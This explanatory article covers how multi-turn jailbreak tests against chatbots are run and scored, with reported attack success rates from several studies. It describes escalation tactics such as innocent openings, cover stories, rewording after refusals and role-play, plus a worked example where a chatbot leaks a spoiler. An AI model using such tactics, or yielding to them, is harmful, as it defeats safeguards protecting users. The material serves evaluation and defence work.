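# Measuring how often chatbot safeguards fail in multi-turn adversarial tests

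## What is a multi-turn adversarial test?

A multi-turn adversarial test measures how often a chatbot's safeguards fail when someone tries to get past them over the course of a conversation. The tester picks a request the chatbot should refuse, tries to get it to comply over several messages, and records whether it did. The percentage of successful attempts, out of many, is the attack success rate (ASR). AI companies and security firms use the ASR to compare models, academics use it to compare attacks, and auditors use it to show lawmakers how well chatbots on the market protect their users.

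The chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a conversation plausibly. These models can write harmful instructions as fluently as harmless ones, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is any safeguard against forbidden output: refusals trained into the model, filters on incoming messages and outgoing replies, a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the conversation), or checks on the user's account. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce output the guardrails are meant to prevent. People disagree about exactly when a jailbreak has occurred, so each test has its own criterion for failure. An attempt counts as a breach if it ends with content that meets that criterion.

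### Why several turns can succeed where one fails

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. Many safeguards work best on a message that states its purpose plainly, so a forbidden request made outright in a single turn is easy for them to catch. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a longer conversation can hide that purpose at first. The early messages set up an innocent context, the model starts to cooperate, and the harmful aim becomes clear only after the model has accepted part of the framing or written some of the material itself. Because the model takes the entire conversation as input for each new reply, its earlier cooperation becomes part of the text it is continuing.

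In a test of four models from 2024, persistence alone explained little of the effect. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, put the same forbidden requests to each model directly, then repeatedly with small changes of wording after each refusal, and then at the end of a conversation that began with safe, related topics and gradually grew more sensitive. Repetition raised the share of successful requests by only 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once. The gradual conversation raised it by 39 to 62 points, although it was about as long as the repeated asking. With GPT-4o, 12% of the requests succeeded directly, 18% with repetition and 71% with the gradual conversation.

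It is less clear how much the extra turns contribute to an attack's success in other tests. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, also found higher success rates for conversations than for single messages with the same harmful aims. But a separate program wrote the single messages, and some of the gap may reflect how well it wrote them. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the attacker's opening message often succeeded by itself, and in those cases the test measured the effect of that message rather than of sustained pressure.

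### How a test runs

Every test has a target (the system under test), an attacker (the person or model that tries to breach it) and a judge (the person or model that decides whether the attempt worked). Each test starts with a scenario, which consists of a forbidden goal and the cover story, user persona and language the attacker uses to pursue it. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study of four chatbots, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) paired each of ten forbidden goals with a harmless topic for the attacker to open with, and ran everything in both English and French.

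The test then runs in a loop. The attacker sends a message, the target replies, and the testing software saves both. The judge compares the reply with the forbidden goal and gives it a score or a yes or no. Then a set of rules, which Zhang and colleagues call the flow controller, determines whether to continue to a new turn, retry the same turn with a reworded message, restart from an earlier point, or stop. The attacker's budget consists of the turns, retries, restarts and queries that these rules allow.

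The criterion for a breach is easy to write down. Let $s_t$ be the judge's score at turn $t$, $\tau$ the score that counts as failure, and $N$ the largest number of turns allowed. The conversation is a breach if

$$s_t \ge \tau \quad \text{for at least one } t \le N.$$

Steel and colleagues set $N = 20$ and $\tau = 0.75$. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing replies. A single reply above $\tau$ counts as a failure, so a target that refuses nineteen times and gives in on the twentieth is recorded the same way as one that gives in immediately.

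In many attacks, the judge's verdict also helps determine the next message, so a mistaken verdict changes the conversation as well as the count of failures. The judge is separate from the product being tested. A chatbot may well have its own monitor, but that monitor is one of the guardrails under test, and the chatbot's developer decides what information it receives.

People can fill all the roles except the target's. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned experienced testers and gave each at most 30 minutes per goal. If the first tester got only partway, a second started from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected the result. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester who produced it, a human reviewer and finally a language model classifier all judged it successful.

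Automated tests use models to write the attacks and score the replies. In the McGill audit, one openly available model wrote every attack and a larger one scored every reply. The judge came from a vendor outside the four companies under audit, so no company's model graded that company's product. The audit cost about $42 in fees for access to outside models, on top of the university's own computing. Attacker models also make mistakes, and the auditors discarded roughly four runs in ten because the attacker had written in the wrong language or revealed that it was conducting a test. Cheaper tests replace the attacker with a fixed script or the judge with a list of refusal phrases.

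### One run, from first message to result

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its new detective novel, and the one firm rule is that the chatbot must not give away the ending. To find out how well the rule holds, a tester gives an attacker model the forbidden goal of learning who the murderer is and how the crime was done. The attacker model writes the user's messages, using the cover story that the user organises a book club. The turn limit and failing score are the same as in the McGill audit.

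The attacker first asks what sort of reader would enjoy the book. The chatbot answers helpfully, but the judge gives the reply 0 because nothing in it helps identify the murderer. On the second turn, the attacker asks for a list of the characters and what each of them wants. The chatbot's reply helps a little, so the judge gives it 0.125. On the third turn, the attacker asks directly who the murderer is. The chatbot declines to spoil the story, and the judge gives that reply 0.

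On the fourth turn, the attacker goes back to the book club and asks which scenes look different on a second reading. The chatbot picks two, both involving the harbour master, but doesn't explain why. The judge scores this 0.5, a strong hint but below the threshold. On the fifth turn, the attacker asks for notes on the final chapter for whoever leads the discussion. The chatbot writes notes that name the harbour master and explain the method. The judge scores them 0.875, and the controller stops the run.

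All of this leaves one line in the results table:

| Run | Scenario | Target | Language | Attacker | Judge | Turn limit | Turns used | Highest score | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Ending / book club | Novel chatbot, version 2.1 | English | Model A | Model B | 20 | 5 | 0.875 | 1 |

The line leaves out most of the conversation, including the refusal on the third turn and the hint on the fourth. If the limit had been four turns, the last column would hold a 0, even with the same chatbot and the same rule. If the failing score had been 0.5, the hint would have ended the run a turn earlier.

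To get the attack success rate, the tester adds up the last column and divides by the number of lines. The McGill audit had 420 valid lines and 145 breaches, so the attacks succeeded in 35% of conversations. The result on any one line depends partly on luck, because both attacker and target can word things differently each time. The auditors ran each combination of goal, language, product and means of access up to three times, and in 27% of the 140 combinations, some runs produced a breach and others produced none.

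### How the method developed

The best-known safety benchmarks use single prompts. *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the technology company Cisco (Conley and Chang, 2026), gives the examples of HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. By 2024, several new defences had cut attack success rates on such tests to nearly zero. Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI then had human testers attack four of these defences, using 240 HarmBench behaviours. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours against one defence whose developers had reported 0% under automated attack. Against the other three, they beat the combined score of six automated attacks by roughly 20 to 65 percentage points. About 92% of their successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. These results seriously undermine the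 near-zero figures, but they don't isolate the effect of using multiple turns, because the tests also replaced software with skilled people. All four defences also protected the same fairly small model, Llama-3-8B.

Larger studies then ran single prompts and multi-turn attacks against the same models. In November 2025 Cisco published results for eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), and SiliconANGLE (2026) put the highest multi-turn success rate at 92.78%. Conley and Chang extended the comparison to 15 closed models in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. But Amazon's Nova Lite failed less often in multi-turn attacks, at 29% compared with about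 64% for single prompts.

Over the same period, auditors began testing finished products. Many academic tests go through the API, the interface developers use to reach a model, but the public uses a consumer app that may have further guardrails around the same model. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT from accounts posing as 13-year-olds. In 2026 it ran a joint investigation with CNN, in which eight of ten popular chatbots failed to consistently stop simulated teenagers from moving towards violent attacks, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*. The McGill audit appeared that June and tested three of its four products through both the API and the consumer app.

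### What to ask of a reported rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate has a definite meaning only if someone has specified the goals, the attacker's conditions and the criterion for success. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) applied a similar rule in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They recorded each attack result with its target, judge, access and attempt budget. When those details were missing, they left out the number and kept only a narrower claim. A reader can do much the same by asking three questions about any figure.

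These rates have different denominators, so comparing them is not a sound way to rank models. The McGill rate is a share of conversations. The rate from the 2024 human testers is a share of goals, and up to three people could try each goal before it counted as a failure for the attackers. Cisco's multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each.

The failure rate a test measures depends on the attack method it uses. Zhang and colleagues ran five published attack methods against GPT-5 with the same goals, the same judges and the same limit of ten interactions. The weakest method succeeded on 7.6% of the goals and the strongest on 25.2%. A company that tested with only the weakest method could truthfully report a failure rate less than a third of the rate under the strongest.

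An attack's measured success rate depends on how the model's replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation-based attack on three small open models, with 50 forbidden requests for each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful on 96.0% of requests, while a language model that graded the content of the replies counted it as successful on 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies selected from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal phrase, so the first judge counts them as breaches.

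## What does a reported failure rate actually estimate?

An attack success rate describes what happened in one set of tests, but people mostly use it to support claims about attacks outside those tests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one, those figures describe the people in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors have to infer something about other patients and accept three-year survival as a fair measure of "better", regardless of side effects and cost. Similarly, anyone who calls one chatbot safer than another because attacks on it succeed less often is generalizing beyond the tests and accepting the success rate as a fair measure of safety, usually without saying so.

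### The quantity behind the percentage

An estimand is the true quantity that a tester estimates from a measured rate. In the drug trial, it is the survival rate among all patients who might take the drug. For an attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues define it with a probabilistic threat model, which consists of success criteria, a distribution of goals and a set of attack conditions. The success criteria are a rule $s$ that scores a reply 1 if it really is forbidden content and 0 otherwise. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which forbidden goals attackers pursue and how often. The conditions specify what the attacker knows, what resources they have and what the rules allow.

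If the attacker gets one attempt per goal, the estimand is

$$\alpha = P_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(R; G) = 1\,\right],$$

where $G$ is a random goal from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R$ is what the target produces when someone attacks it with that goal under those conditions. In a multi-turn test, $R$ is the target's side of the whole conversation.

Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly. A tester has a finite list of goals instead of $\mathcal{D}$, and a judge $J$ instead of $s$. With $n$ goals and one attempt at each, the reported rate is

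$$\widehat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; G_i).$$

In the McGill audit, Steel and colleagues took their ten goals from six of the seven harm categories in a Canadian online safety bill. Their attacker simulated a determined user who knows something about getting past refusals, and the consumer accounts were new, with no chat history. So each product's rate estimates how often a user like that would succeed within 20 turns on goals like those ten, not how often ordinary users come across harmful content. The overall figure of 35% is harder to interpret because its mix of attempts doesn't match any real population. It pools 60 runs from each of four consumer apps and three APIs, so an API that only developers use counts as much as an app with a huge public audience.

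Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate isn't a property of the model, since the attack method and the judge also affect the result.

A definition of an unsafe reply can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure that rate very accurately, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

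### When comparing two rates makes sense

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two reported failure rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) to be comparable. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a sound measurement of its own estimand.

Comparisons of failure rates between kinds of harm often lack coherence. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would have the same problem, however many patients took part. Test designers rarely match the difficulty of the goals across categories, so a model may fail more often on adult content than on hate speech because the adult-content test was harder, not because its adult-content guardrails are weaker. The comparison would make sense if both sets of goals came from real conversations,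 because the two rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use.

Reported failure rates aren't valid measurements if some of the supposedly forbidden goals are harmless, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. Using the same goals and judge for every model doesn't fully solve this, because a judge can misread one model's way of refusing. The procedures also don't always have to match. For example, a fair test in English and French needs different wording in each language but the same definition of harm.

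A tester who only wants to know whether a breach is possible can skip all of this, since one genuine transcript settles the matter.

### What the denominator counts

Suppose a tester pursues ten goals in six conversations each. Each conversation contains two separate attacks and ten replies. Twelve of the sixty conversations contain exactly one failing reply, and those twelve conversations involve five of the goals. The same transcripts then support four different failure rates:

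| Unit | Failures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 12 | 600 | 2% |
| Attacks | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| Conversations | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Goals | 5 | 10 | 50% |

All four are correct in some sense. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that screen incoming messages, counts conversations, while Nguyen and colleagues count goals. Chouldechova and colleagues think the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the usual figure is the share of goals on which an attacker succeeded, and studies allow different numbers of attacks per goal.

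The McGill results show how much the choice of unit can change the failure rate. The audit had three valid runs for each of 140 test combinations, and about 38 combinations gave mixed results. Since there were 145 breaches in total, another 23 to 35 combinations must have been breached in all three runs. Counting a combination as breached if any of its three runs ended in a breach would therefore have raised the overall rate from 35% to between 44% and 52%.

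Testers who use several attack methods can count a goal as breached if any method works on it, or they can report the rate for the single most successful method. If two methods each succeed on 30 goals out of 100, and never on the same goal, the any-method rate is 60% and the best-method rate is 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" in use for both. The best-method rate tends to be too high when testers use the same goals to pick the best method and to report its rate, because some of that method's lead may be luck.

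### One attempt and many attempts

The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the any-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts does. Let $p$ be the chance of success on one attempt at a given goal. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

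If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. This chance rises only because there are more attempts, since the probability of success on each attempt stays the same.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, which sampled replies under many generation settings, scored 89%, and an established rival scored 31%. For their own method, they generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The rival method refined its attack text over 500 steps but got only one reply per goal, at the end. Because the 89%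 was essentially a best-of-392 rate and the 31% a one-attempt rate, we can't tell from the published figures which method is better. A closer match would have counted a success for the rival if any of 392 of its intermediate versions had worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 100 forbidden requests, sampling 49 replies to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none. With 49 attempts, a small chance per attempt is often enough to produce at least one success.

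An average one-attempt rate is not enough to work out an any-of-K rate. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 goals out of 100 and never on the other 80. Its one-attempt and any-of-49 rates are both 20%. An attack with a 20% chance on every goal has the same one-attempt rate, but its any-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In the McGill audit, putting the 35% average into the formula with $K = 3$ gives 72%, well above the true range of 44% to 52%.

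Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting $p$ vary between prompts. They assume that its values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Averaging the formula over that distribution gives

$$1-\frac{B(a,\,b+K)}{B(a,\,b)},$$

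where $B$ is the beta function. From 100 samples, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

On older models, repetition alone can do nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and gave them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 highly random samples per request, at least one reply counted as a breach for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and some of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports an any-of-$K$ rate for a new attack should show that it beats asking the plain question $K$ times.

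Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary randomness setting. When they put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, the judge that looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, and the one that graded content did so on half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A large $K$ also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If the model gives 100 harmless replies for each goal and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one reply for about 63% of the goals.

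The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated-sampling attacks, points out that the variation can come only from the attacker's message or from the target and its defences. If neither varies, 100 attempts are one attempt copied 100 times. The study recommends counting the distinct replies to each goal as a check. It also estimates any-of-N rates from stored attempts. If $k$ of $M$ attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes a success is

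$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

With one success among ten stored attempts, for instance, a random five include it half the time.

In a multi-turn test, an attempt is normally a whole conversation. The turns within it are not independent attempts, because the attacker adapts each message to the last reply. A conversation usually counts as a failure if any one reply fails, so with a 20-turn limit, a "one-attempt" failure rate measures how often the attacker succeeds when given up to 20 chances.

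Which rate is more useful depends on the question. An any-of-K rate is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve, but a large $K$ can hide differences between models. Two models with one-attempt rates of 1% and 5% both reach at least 98% after 392 attempts. Kaur illustrates this loss of information with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a test succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the test instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failures in a row raise those odds less than eightfold.

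### How far chance can move a rate

Anthropic's Claude Haiku, reached through its API, had the lowest breach rate in the McGill audit, at one in 60 runs (1.7%). Another 60 runs might easily have produced none or three. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a tester repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

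The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and for one breach in 60 it gives a range from −1.6% to 4.9%. A negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For one breach in 60 runs, the Wilson interval is about 0.3% to 8.9%. *Automating Deception* (2025), a study of automated multi-turn attacks, uses Wilson intervals because they remain reliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

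Even the upper end of Claude Haiku's interval is far below the 62% that the auditors measured for Gemini's API, whose interval runs from about 49% to 73%. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It could easily explain the difference between the two Gemini versions in the audit, at 58% and 62%, as the auditors say.

Zero breaches don't mean a zero failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a breach is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so

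$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Claude Haiku had no breaches in its 30 English runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a breach, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Kaur measures how strongly a clean result, meaning zero failures, favours one possible failure rate over another. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A clean result in a test this size is therefore very weak evidence that a developer has halved an already rare failure.

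None of these intervals accounts for errors from a bad judge or an unsuitable list of goals, and adding more runs doesn't reduce those errors.

### Why sixty runs of ten goals are not sixty tests

The formulas so far treat every run as independent, but the audit's 60 runs on Claude Haiku were clustered by goal, with ten goals each tried three times in each of two languages. If a model firmly refuses one of those goals, it will probably refuse it in all six runs, so the later runs add little information.

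They measure it with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. At $\rho = 0$, runs of the same goal are no more alike than runs of different goals, and at $\rho = 1$ they always agree. For $m$ runs in a group, each with variance $\sigma^2$, every pair of runs has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. Adding these up and dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's average, which also appears in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026):

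$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs needed for an equally precise estimate.

Cisco's study averaged 466 multi-turn attacks per model, with about 4.8 attacks in each conversation. If $\rho$, the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation, were 0.5, the design effect would be $1 + 3.8 \times 0.5 = 2.9$, and the 466 attacks would be about as informative as 160 independent ones. For a failure rate of 25%, the margin of error would grow from 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Conley and Chang calculate their margins with the simple formula and warn that it may understate the uncertainty.

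For Cisco's attacks, $\rho = 0.5$ is only an assumption, but the McGill repeats suggest that such values occur. Across its app and API, ChatGPT failed in half of its runs. Three independent runs, each with a 50% chance of a breach, would give mixed results 75% of the time. ChatGPT's runs gave mixed results in only 35% of combinations, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.5. The same calculation for Gemini gives roughly 0.3.

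For 60 runs in ten groups of six, a $\rho$ of 0.5 gives a design effect of 3.5 and an effective sample size of about 17. More repeats of the same ten goals would hardly help, since at that $\rho$ even a million runs would be equivalent to no more than 20 independent ones. Claude Haiku was breached only once, which is too little data to estimate $\rho$ for that model. A cautious reader could count goals instead of runs. One of the ten goals was breached in up to six tries, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%.

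Whether clustering matters this much depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If a regulator cares only about those ten goals, repeating them is a good way to learn how a product handles them. But if the ten goals represent a wider range of harmful requests, the tester needs more goals. A 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. The trade publication Executive Gov explains that the first refers to a fixed set of questions and the second to the broader population of similar questions.

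Many evaluations report standard errors that are too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites a 2024 finding by Miller that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the real ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. To estimate uncertainty, the paper resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. An auditor could likewise resample whole goals, keeping all the runs of each goal together.

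Clustering also affects comparisons. In the McGill audit, attacks on the newer Gemini API succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones, and the auditors judged the gap too large to be noise. The gap would be about 2.5 standard errors if all the runs were independent, but only about 2.0, which is borderline, if $\rho$ were 0.3 among the three runs of each goal. However, both languages used the same ten goals, so comparing them goal by goal would remove some of the variation and could strengthen the evidence.

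Attacks can be near-copies of one another even when their goals differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking of models by their resistance to attack, breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques and measures how much any two have in common. It then calculates an effective number of attacks, which ranges from one, if all the jailbreaks use identical components, to the full count, if they have nothing distinctive in common.

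## How often do current models fail in automated tests?

In three large automated studies published between November 2025 and May 2026, the multi-turn attack success rate ranged from 8% for one model to 100% for two others. All three studies tested models directly, without the system prompts and filters that finished products usually add. Some of the range reflects real differences between models, but the studies also counted different things, set different limits on the attacker and used different judges. One model failed twice as often in one study as in another.

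### Fifteen closed models

Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to each reply, for example by rewording a request after a refusal. The single-turn rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, and the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded.

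| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
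| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Anthropic's other four models failed on at most 3.64% of single prompts and on 13% to 16% of multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-5.4, failed on about 12% of multi-turn attacks, half the rate of the full-size model.

The median multi-turn failure rate was 16.2%, far below the 88% at the top of the table, and ten of the 15 models failed on fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Seven models fell between 11% and 16%, but their order means little because the simple margin of error in that range is about 3 points either way, before allowing for clustering. But chance can't explain the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

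Attack success rates also varied far more between models than between Cisco's five attack strategies. Across all models combined, the success rate ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

### Do the extra turns explain the gap?

Conley and Chang present the rise from single-turn to multi-turn rates as the effect of the attacker's persistence. For example, they attribute GPT-5.4's ninefold increase to "multi-turn pressure". Elsewhere they call their design "comparative rather than causal", which describes the method more accurately.

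To isolate the effect of the extra turns, a tester would have to pursue the same goals in both formats and use the same judge. Conley and Chang don't match the tests goal by goal. They sort the single prompts by content types such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn attacks by categories such as murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions). Cisco's team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates. A different selection would have changed the single-turn rates and therefore the gaps.

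We can't tell whether the judge was the same either. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without rechecking them. They leave the mix of human and automated review outside the scope of their study.

An attack that lasts several turns also gives the attacker several chances. Ten independent attempts with a 2.74% chance each would produce at least one success 24% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate. But repetition alone added little in the experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, so extra chances probably aren't the whole explanation. Their experiment tested only older models, but it is also better evidence that gradual conversations work, because they used the same requests in every format.

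All three Amazon Nova models failed much less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, which is the clearest sign that the tests differed in more than the number of turns. If the goals, techniques and judge had been the same, a multi-turn attacker could have opened with the single prompt and done at least as well. Either the single prompts included goals or techniques that the multi-turn attacks lacked, or the judging was different.

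Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Chang as saying that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use". That seems too strong, because Cisco's single prompts succeeded twice as often against Nova Micro as its multi-turn attacks did.

Comparisons between models within the same test are more reliable, because Cisco used the same testing software and prompt banks for all 15. But a model's rank in one test can be a poor guide to its rank in the other. For example, Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate on single prompts and the lowest in multi-turn attacks.

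Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule is not enough on its own, because it flags Nova 2 Lite but would miss a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and argues in its summary of the study that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring. That interest is a good reason to examine the interpretation closely, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Conley and Chang also report the Amazon results prominently, even though those results complicate the argument.

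A test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, produced much higher rates than Cisco's. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports a success rate of 4.3% at baseline, 61.0% with single-turn jailbreak techniques and 78.5% with multi-turn ones, compared with 23.50% in Cisco's multi-turn test. Single-turn techniques were therefore enough to produce most of the rise. The extra turns may have contributed more or less than the 17.5-point difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, since the two kinds of attack may have had different budgets. Promptfoo ran the assessment on the day of the model's release and focused it on jailbreaks and harmful content.

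### Open-weight models

Cisco's earlier study has similar comparison problems. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single prompts each, drawn at random from a private database. In the multi-turn test, they pursued 96 forbidden goals using five strategies, in conversations averaging five to ten turns. They counted a conversation as a breach if the attacker achieved the goal.

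On average, attacks succeeded in 13% of single-prompt tests and 64% of conversations. Mistral Large 2 failed most often in conversations, at 92.78%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 87.02%, Qwen3-32B at 86.18% and DeepSeek V3.1 at 79.65%. The rates were lower for Phi-4 (54.20%), GLM-4.5-Air (48.36%), GPT-OSS 20B (39.66%) and Gemma 3 1B (25.86%).

Cisco's headline claim that multi-turn attacks worked two to ten times as often as single-turn ones only loosely matches the paper's figures, which give ratios from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The sample size is unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", which would mean about 62 per model if it is a total. That is too few to try all 96 goals with all five strategies on every model, so 499 may be the number per model.

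A bigger concern is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both wrote the multi-turn attacks and scored the replies. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may include false positives and false negatives but don't estimate how many. A weak attacker could make the failure rates too low, while a poor judge could bias them in either direction.

They suggest that the differences between models reflect developers' priorities. Google emphasised safety in its documentation for Gemma, for example, while Meta left more of the safety work to the developers who build on Llama. This is plausible, but with only eight models from eight developers, we can't separate the effect of priorities from the effects of other differences. Gemma 3 1B is also tiny by current standards, so it may sometimes have avoided a breach because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted.

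In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested ten models from eight companies on the same 100 forbidden goals from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. TEMPEST is an automated attack that explores several versions of a conversation in parallel, drops the unpromising branches and continues the others. A goal counted as breached if the judge scored any reply in any branch 10 out of 10 for harm. Against a larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on all 100 goals.

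| Model | Goals breached out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 |
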